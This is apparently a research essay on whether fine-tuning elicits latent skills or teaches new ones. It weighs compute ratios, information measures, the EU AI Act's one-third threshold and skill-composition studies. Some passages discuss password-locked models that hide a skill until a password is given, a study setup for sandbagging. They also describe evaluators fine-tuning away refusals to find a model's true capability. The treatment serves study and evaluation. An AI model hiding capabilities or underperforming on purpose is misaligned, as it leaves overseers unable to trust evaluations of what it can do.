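Fine-tuning processed 6.3% as many tokens as pretraining. It took about 56 hours of processor time, or 7.3% of the roughly 770 hours used for pretraining. The model's score on HumanEval, the set of programming problems written to test Codex, rose from 29% to 51%.

Near-copies of the test problems don't explain the gain. When Gunasekar and colleagues removed over 40% of the exercises for resembling HumanEval problems, even loosely, and trained again, the model still scored 45.1%. The fine-tuned model also got better at using Pygame and Tkinter, two code libraries that did not appear in the exercises. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining. That sounds like elicitation, but the evidence on libraries is only a handful of examples. The exercises could also have taught the model to follow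 the logic of a request, while its knowledge of the commands came from pretraining. Still, the evidence for elicitation is, if anything, stronger here than for the largest Minerva model, even though this run used more fine-tuning compute relative to pretraining.

### Cheap improvements and what they are worth

Davidson and colleagues surveyed published methods for improving a model after pretraining. Some involve fine-tuning, while others change only the prompt or choose among several answers. To compare the benefits, they estimated how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement:

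compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

*C* is the training compute of a model that uses the method, and *C*′ is the training compute a model without it would need to reach the same score. The gain, *C*′/*C*, was above 5 for most of the methods and above 20 for some. Fine-tuning, where a method involved it, typically used less than 1% of the pretraining compute and sometimes less than 0.01%.

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser, using about 0.01% of the pretraining compute. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than using a model with about 13 times as many parameters (175 billion instead of 13 billion).

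Fine-tuning can bring a benefit far out of proportion to its compute whether it elicits a latent skill or teaches a new one, because it is aimed at one task, while most pretraining text has nothing to do with that task. Davidson and colleagues point out that a high figure can also mean that extra pretraining barely helps on a particular test. Their rough extrapolation for Minerva's further training gives a gain of 1,700 on MATH and 5 on GSM8K, and they consider some of these estimates implausibly high. They ran no experiments of their own, and for many methods the published results allowed only a lower bound.

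Fine-tuning with little compute can raise a model's benchmark scores without eliciting or teaching the underlying skill. Toolformer fine-tuned a model with about 6 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, using about 0.1% of the model's pretraining compute. The model then beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, on mathematics benchmarks. The calculator did the arithmetic, so the fine-tuning didn't need to elicit or teach it. The model had to learn when to call the calculator and what to type.

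### The European Union's one-third rule

The best-known official use of the ratio is in the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the guidelines, a second company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, though this threshold is indicative.

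The second company may not know the original figure or be able to estimate it. In that case, the threshold depends on the kind of model:

- For a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The fallback can give a different result from the main rule. By the six-operations formula, pretraining LLaMA 65B took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of which is 1.8 × 10²³. A company that used 10²³ FLOP to modify the model would be under the threshold if it knew the original figure and over it if it didn't, even though the model's skills would be the same in both cases.

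This is a reasonable way to allocate paperwork, but it does not define a capability, and the European Commission does not claim that it does. The Commission's stated reasons are that such a large modification will probably change the model significantly, use a lot of new data, and, for the most capable models, create risks that the original provider could not have foreseen. None of these reasons depends on whether a skill was latent. A new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification, but if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission.

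Nor does staying below one third mean that a model learned nothing new. The smallest Minerva model would fall below it at 21%, despite a ninefold rise in its MATH score on material absent from pretraining. Codex would be a borderline case. It trained on 100 billion tokens, a third of the 300 billion that Davidson and colleagues give for GPT-3 models, although its developers described the compute of the two stages as similar. (Both models predate the rule, and their developers were modifying their own models.)

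The July 2025 guidelines state that few modifications reached the threshold at the time and that the rule is mainly meant for future ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission still bases its enforcement on them, and it set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing providers' duties with fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

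### Fine-tuning budgets in safety evaluations

Evaluators who test models for dangerous skills have a different reason to care how much compute fine-tuning takes. They want to know what someone could make the model do after it is released or its weights are stolen. They commonly fine-tune the model for basic abilities such as following instructions and using tools, improve it further on practice tasks, and then test it on separate ones. They then look at why it still fails. If it refused or got the format wrong, a little more fine-tuning would probably fix that, so they correct the problem or count the attempt as a success. If it reasoned badly about a difficult technical point, and earlier efforts on the practice tasks hadn't helped, they count the attempt as a failure.

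This procedure doesn't require a verdict on whether fine-tuning elicited a skill or taught it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best available methods and still treat the result as a lower bound, since better methods may follow. They suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered a warning threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks.

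A budget stated only in compute would leave out demonstration quality, which often limited how much skill Greenblatt and colleagues could recover from their locked models.

### The same fine-tuning after longer pretraining

Because pretraining compute is the denominator, the ratio can change even if the fine-tuning doesn't. phi-1's 3.1 billion tokens of exercises came to 6.3% of a short pretraining run. A 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's list of examples trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the same exercises would come to about 0.009% of a run that long. A 1% cutoff would classify the first case as teaching and the second as elicitation.

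This reasoning has some merit, because a model that has trained on 700 times as much text is more likely to have encountered examples of the skill already. But that depends on how much of the text is relevant, which the total doesn't show. If the extra trillions of tokens contained no Python, they would lower the ratio without giving the model any of the skill that the exercises demonstrate.

Data quality also affects how much compute a model needs to learn a skill. Gunasekar and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters from scratch on Python code. The score on HumanEval levelled off at 12.19% with unfiltered code, even after 96,000 steps, but reached 17.68% after 36,000 steps with code filtered for educational value. Neither model had an earlier skill to elicit, yet the better one used less than half the compute. Learning a skill with little compute can therefore reflect good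 training data rather than elicitation.

### Compute spent by a teacher model

The usual calculation also leaves out the compute used to generate the demonstrations. GPT-3.5 wrote phi-1's exercises, and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the twenty solutions in the Nvidia experiment. In an extreme case, the developers of Orca, another Microsoft model, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took 2.5% of the pretraining compute.

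Pretraining the base model took an estimated 8 × 10²² FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, 250 times as much. Counting even 1% of GPT-4's training toward Orca's fine-tuning would raise the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute from 2.5% to over 250%. But no share is obviously the right one to count, because most of GPT-4's training had nothing to do with the answers Orca learned from, and the same training served every other use of GPT-4. A similar problem arises when human experts supply the answers, because their years of study use no FLOP.

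When the European Commission assesses whether a model has systemic risk, it excludes the compute used to train a teacher model but counts the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including data the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. This boundary is workable for a regulator, but it is less useful for finding where a skill came from, because the skill may have developed during the teacher's training.

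### Reinforcement learning and wasted attempts

A high ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute is no more reliable as a sign that fine-tuning taught a skill, particularly with reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning took about 0.2% of pretraining compute for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions. Developers now use reinforcement learning much more heavily to train reasoning models, so that estimate is a poor guide to current models.

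Much of the cost comes from generating answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all of the same length, and the developer trains only on the successful one. Each token of that solution then costs

2 × 1,000 + 6 = 2,006 operations per parameter

If a person had supplied the same solution as a demonstration, it would have taken six units of compute. The model trains on the same text in both cases, but the case in which it finds the solution itself uses more than 300 times as much compute. That case is the stronger one for elicitation, yet the compute test would make it look more like teaching.

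Random rewards can't teach mathematics, yet they require the same sort of sampling and training as correct rewards.

### Teaching a narrow subject on a small budget

The experiment with medical codes is the most direct counterexample to the criterion. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 codes, with five wordings of each question, for 20 epochs, which makes 80,000 question-and-answer pairs. At a generous estimate of 100 tokens each, they come to 8 million tokens, fewer than LIMA's 11.25 million. That would be less than 0.0006% of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to pretrain the much older LLaMA 65B.

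By this measure, the run took less compute than LIMA's. Yet afterward the model could state more than 500 codes that it had not produced once in 50 attempts before. For nearly all of these codes, fine-tuning must have either taught the model the code or strengthened a very faint memory of it.

Restricting the criterion to skills would exclude the list of codes but not solve the problem, because a skill can be as small as a list. For an invented notation with one page of rules, training for ten epochs on a thousand worked examples of 500 tokens each would take 5 million tokens. Pretraining uses so much compute because it covers many subjects at once, so its total is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to add one more.

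## Whether quick learning shows that the skill was already there

Quick learning is good evidence that a model already had most of what a skill requires, but it may have had only the parts of the skill and an efficient way of learning the rest. So researchers are only partly right when they argue, using example counts, bits, program length or compute, that a model that needed very little training to do something could already do it.

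### The argument from quick learning

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A model fails at a task before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards.
2. Succeeding at the task takes a lot of information.
3. The fine-tuning examples supplied only a little.
4. So most of the information was already in the model.
5. So the model already had the skill, and fine-tuning elicited it.

Either claim about information can be false. A model that beat a predictable opponent at tic-tac-toe needed only a few memorised moves, so success took very little information. Examples can also supply more information than their excess description length suggests, because that measure leaves out whatever the questions convey. But both claims are plausible for many tasks, including the school mathematics that Olmo3-32B could mostly do after a few thousand bits were added.

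A model can have the information a skill requires without having the skill. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. But someone who has only read the rules still plays badly, because working out what they imply takes a great deal of thought and practice. Training can do some of that work for a model. For example, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts can add skill while adding very little outside information.

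### A new card game

Suppose a woman reads a one-page rulebook for a card game that a friend invented last week, and twenty minutes later she is playing sensibly. The page can't have taught her to read, count, remember which cards have been played or guess what an opponent is holding. She already had those skills, and they are most of what the game requires, but she couldn't play it until she read the rules.

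She did already have a more general skill, picking up card games, and the rulebook only directed it. But being able to learn games like this one is different from being able to play it. If "already had the skill" can mean "could learn it quickly", the conclusion follows by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what she could do beforehand.

Language models can do something similar with a written text. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 documents containing new or obscure material, such as the mechanics of an invented game or the legal system of a fictional country. A model without the documents solved under 1% of the tasks based on them. With the documents, the best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Its weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from reading. The score is still low, which shows that a model can fail to use rules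 it has been given, and *CL-bench* attributes many of the errors to models ignoring the text.

Quick learning is stronger evidence that a skill was already there if models rarely learn new skills as quickly. Suppose that 100 examples are enough to elicit nine in ten latent skills and to teach three in ten new ones. If a skill was equally likely to be latent or new, learning it within 100 examples raises the probability that it was latent from 50% to 75%. If that probability was 10% to begin with, it rises to only 25%. I made these rates up, and I don't know of a good estimate of the real ones.

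### Combining skills the model already has

Experiments on combining skills come closest to the card game, because researchers can check that a model knows each skill before asking it to combine them. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, used 101 language skills, from rhetorical devices to common-sense reasoning. Each prompt named some skills and a topic, and the model had to show all of the skills in a very short passage. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on passages written by GPT-4, then tested it on 48 skills that never appeared in combination in the training data.

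| Fine-tuning passages | One skill | Two skills | Three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% |
| One skill each | 87% | 43% | 5% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% |

Practice with single skills nearly doubled the model's success at showing one, but barely helped it combine three. If the only difficulty had been getting each skill right, a success rate of 87% per skill would have given about 66% for three. Practice at combining *other* skills made much more difference. So the model had the parts and still had to learn to put them together. (The paper's abstract describes the 48 skills as unseen in fine-tuning, but the single-skill passages drew on all 101.)

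This took almost 14,000 passages, which is not especially quick. But there is good reason to expect that a model can learn some combinations from few examples. There are 166,650 ways to choose three skills from 101, so identifying a particular trio takes only about 17 bits. A few examples could easily provide that much information, even if the model had never combined those three skills before. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a general learner has to reuse simple skills instead of learning every combination from scratch.

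Studies conflict on whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform strings of text. After the model had learned the functions separately, reinforcement learning enabled it to apply one after another in pairings it had not practised, and then to handle longer chains. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not produce these abilities. The researchers conclude that the model acquired new skills.

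*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought no improvement unless earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two, even though the model could solve the individual problems. This is probably because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Yuan and colleagues seem to have trained on chains of two, where a lucky success is more likely than on longer chains.

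The kind of combination matters too. In *OMEGA* (2025), a Qwen model often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after training, but improved much less on problems that required combining two of them. Models in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) wrote correct simulation programs for 60–70% of unseen combinations of features, perhaps because merging two pieces of code is often enough. Their success rate stayed near zero on kinds of motion that required a new idea. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on basic skills helped little when the target task also required an unfamiliar operation, while training on the target task itself helped a lot.

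Having the component skills can still make later learning much more effective. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two ways of training a small Llama model. Teaching the separate skills first and then using reinforcement learning gave 36.9% on the hardest kind of new combination, compared with 10.5% for supervised fine-tuning on combined tasks. A model with the right component skills may therefore learn a new skill quickly, and it would be a mistake to infer from that speed that the new skill was already there.

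### Aristotle, Fodor and trying

Aristotle draws a similar distinction in *On the Soul*. He says that any human being is potentially a knower, because humans can learn. Someone who has studied grammar is potentially a knower in a stronger sense, because she can use her knowledge at will unless something prevents her. The card player had only the weaker potential before she read the rules. A password-locked model has the stronger kind, but the lock prevents it from using the skill. Anyone who infers from quick learning that the skill was already there is mistaking the weaker kind of potential for the stronger.

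Jerry Fodor's "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy" (1981) distinguishes triggering a concept from learning it. An experience triggers a concept if it merely causes someone to have it. Someone learns a concept if they work it out using the experience as evidence. Random rewards look like triggers, because a coin toss is not evidence about mathematics. The woman seems to have learned from the rulebook, because she would have played differently if it had contained a different rule.

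One useful experiment is to change the content of the demonstrations and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. A model that starts following an altered rule presumably got that rule from the demonstrations. But the test isn't decisive for skills. Password-locked models often performed below their hidden level after training on weak answers, so the content mattered even though the skill was already there. The models learned from the demonstrations which of their existing skills to use, and how well to perform.

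Fodor had also made a more radical argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He argued that people learn a concept by testing hypotheses about it, so they must already be able to represent the right one. This resembles the argument from quick learning and is open to the same reply. A language may have all the words needed to state a rule that nobody has ever thought of, so being able to represent a hypothesis doesn't mean having already formed it. Fodor accepted that people build complex concepts out of simpler ones.

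Some philosophers, going back at least to G. E. Moore, have also defined ability by what would happen if someone tried. In one version for language models, a model is capable of a task if, under some suitable prompt and sampling method, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. One sign of a real attempt is that the output changes when the problem changes, but not when only the wording does. Researchers could test the tic-tac-toe models this way by having the opponent play differently. A model that kept repeating its memorised moves would not count as trying to play well.

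On this view, a fine-tuned model is a different model from the original, so its success is only indirect evidence of what the original could do. That seems right for the card game, because the woman would have failed if she had tried to play before reading the rules. The definition is less helpful for long reasoning, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct hardly ever attempted it before fine-tuning, so there are few attempts to judge.

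### What a model can reach

Li and Liu ask what a model could already reach instead of whether it "had" a skill. Their reweighting formula comes from minimising a quantity modelled on free energy in physics:

*F*(*q*) = (average of *E* under *q*) + *β* · KL(*q* ‖ *p*₀)

As before, *p*₀ and *q* are the model's probabilities before and after training, and *E* is low for answers the training favours. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* has moved from *p*₀. A large *β* penalises this movement heavily.

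In reinforcement learning, *E* is minus the reward *R*. For two possible answers *a* and *b*, the reweighting formula then gives

log [*q*(*a*)/*q*(*b*)] = log [*p*₀(*a*)/*p*₀(*b*)] + [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)]/*β*

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns one more point of reward than a wrong one. Training would raise the success rate to about 13% with *β* = 0.2, and to about 96% with *β* = 0.1. A large improvement can therefore come from making a rare behaviour common.

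But the formula can't tell us whether fine-tuning taught the model something. To apply it to supervised fine-tuning, Li and Liu set

*E* = −*β* · log(*p*_demo/*p*₀)

where *p*_demo is the probability of an answer in the demonstrations. Substituting this into the reweighting formula gives *q* = *p*_demo, whatever the demonstrations contain. Every successful fine-tuning run then counts as reweighting, including one that teaches arbitrary medical codes, as long as the original probabilities weren't exactly zero. The distinction has to come from what counts as reachable.

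Li and Liu describe four kinds of behaviour. The first is common under ordinary sampling, and the second is rare but turns up in a large number of attempts. Making either kind more frequent is elicitation. The third requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so the model may need search, tools or feedback to reach it. The fourth is outside the model's range altogether and requires new information or a different learning process. The card game is an example of the fourth kind, since the model would need the rules.

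The boundaries depend on the model, the sampling method, how success is judged and the budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability of success, one below which a task is effectively impossible and one above which the model can do it reliably. Many tasks fall between them. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Making the steps more reliable can therefore turn a task the model almost always fails into one it usually completes, without adding a new kind of step.

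The budget causes a deeper problem, because Li and Liu let it include optimisation as well as sampling. If it includes training on a thousand demonstrations, anything the model learns from them was reachable by definition, and the argument from quick learning becomes circular. Leaving training out avoids this, but the test would then wrongly count some password-locked skills as unreachable. I think leaving training out is still better, because the test's result can then differ from that of fine-tuning.

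This also explains part of the disagreement over combined skills. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat already combined three skills in 4% of its attempts. Its later improvement would probably count as elicitation under Li and Liu's test with a budget of 100 attempts, even though the model needed practice at combining skills to improve.

### Ten answers for every problem

A small amount of information means something different if a model receives that much for every problem. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem, asked Claude Opus, a stronger model, ten yes/no questions about it, and tried again with the answers. On the easier benchmarks, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had initially failed.

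Much of that recovery didn't depend on Opus. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions:

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
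| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku recovered nearly as much there by itself. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the researchers picked problems that Haiku got wrong the first time, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds. The control results are decent evidence that Haiku could already solve some of these problems with more thought, but they don't show that ten bits gave it Opus's abilities.

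Ten bits are also enough to specify the answer to an AIME problem. The answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten well-chosen yes/no questions can identify it without any mathematics. Opus could see the correct answer when it replied, so its replies could reveal part of the solution as well as its own knowledge. Judging by its AIME score, Haiku didn't exploit this very well.

More importantly, Haiku receives ten new bits of help with each problem, so it would receive 10,000 bits for 1,000 problems and a million for 100,000. The short program that adapted Olmo3-32B to school mathematics stays the same length however many problems the model solves. It can't contain the answers to all of them, so the model must do most of the solving. Similarly, the card game's one-page rulebook covers every hand. Success with information given once can support the claim that a learner already had most of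 what it needed, but success with ten new bits per problem is much weaker evidence for it.

### Five cases and four measures

The table compares the card game with four kinds of experiment from earlier sections. Most entries are missing or rough, because researchers have rarely applied more than one measure to the same training run.

| Case | Examples | Bits absorbed (EDL) | Program length | Compute relative to pretraining |
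|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format (LIMA) | 1,000 | Not measured | Not measured | About 0.0008% |
| Reasoning from solutions with wrong answers (Berkeley) | 4,618 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| New facts (medical codes) | 4,000 | Not measured; roughly 8,000 | Not measured; roughly 8,000 bits | Not measured; under 0.0006% |
| Hidden skills (password-locked models) | One to several hundred | Not measured | Not measured; 47 bits for a ten-letter password | Not measured |
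| Card game (imagined) | One rulebook | Not measured | Not measured; at most about 24,000 bits for the rules | Not measured |

For the medical codes, compute gives the wrong answer, because the compute ratio is probably even lower than LIMA's. Program length works better, but only if we compare programs with and without access to the model. The list of codes takes roughly 8,000 bits with or without the model, so the model contributes almost nothing.

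The number of examples needed to elicit a hidden skill varies widely, probably largely because a multiple-choice letter carries so little information. Counting bits instead of examples should narrow the range. Program length could still mislead an evaluator who didn't know the password that unlocks the skill.

The reasoning case is harder because the verdict depends on whether the skill is defined as getting the right answers or as working through a problem at length. Filling in the missing cells wouldn't settle this, since all four measures count how much training or information a model needed, while the disagreement is about what it learned. The wrong answers also complicate EDL, which would differ between a test of correct solutions and a test of equally faulty ones.

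Chat format and the card game would both look like elicitation on any of these measures, because both need only a small addition. I would call only the first elicitation, because a base Mistral model could already give reasonable first replies with no sample conversations in its prompt. The woman playing the card game couldn't have played a hand without the rulebook, except by luck.
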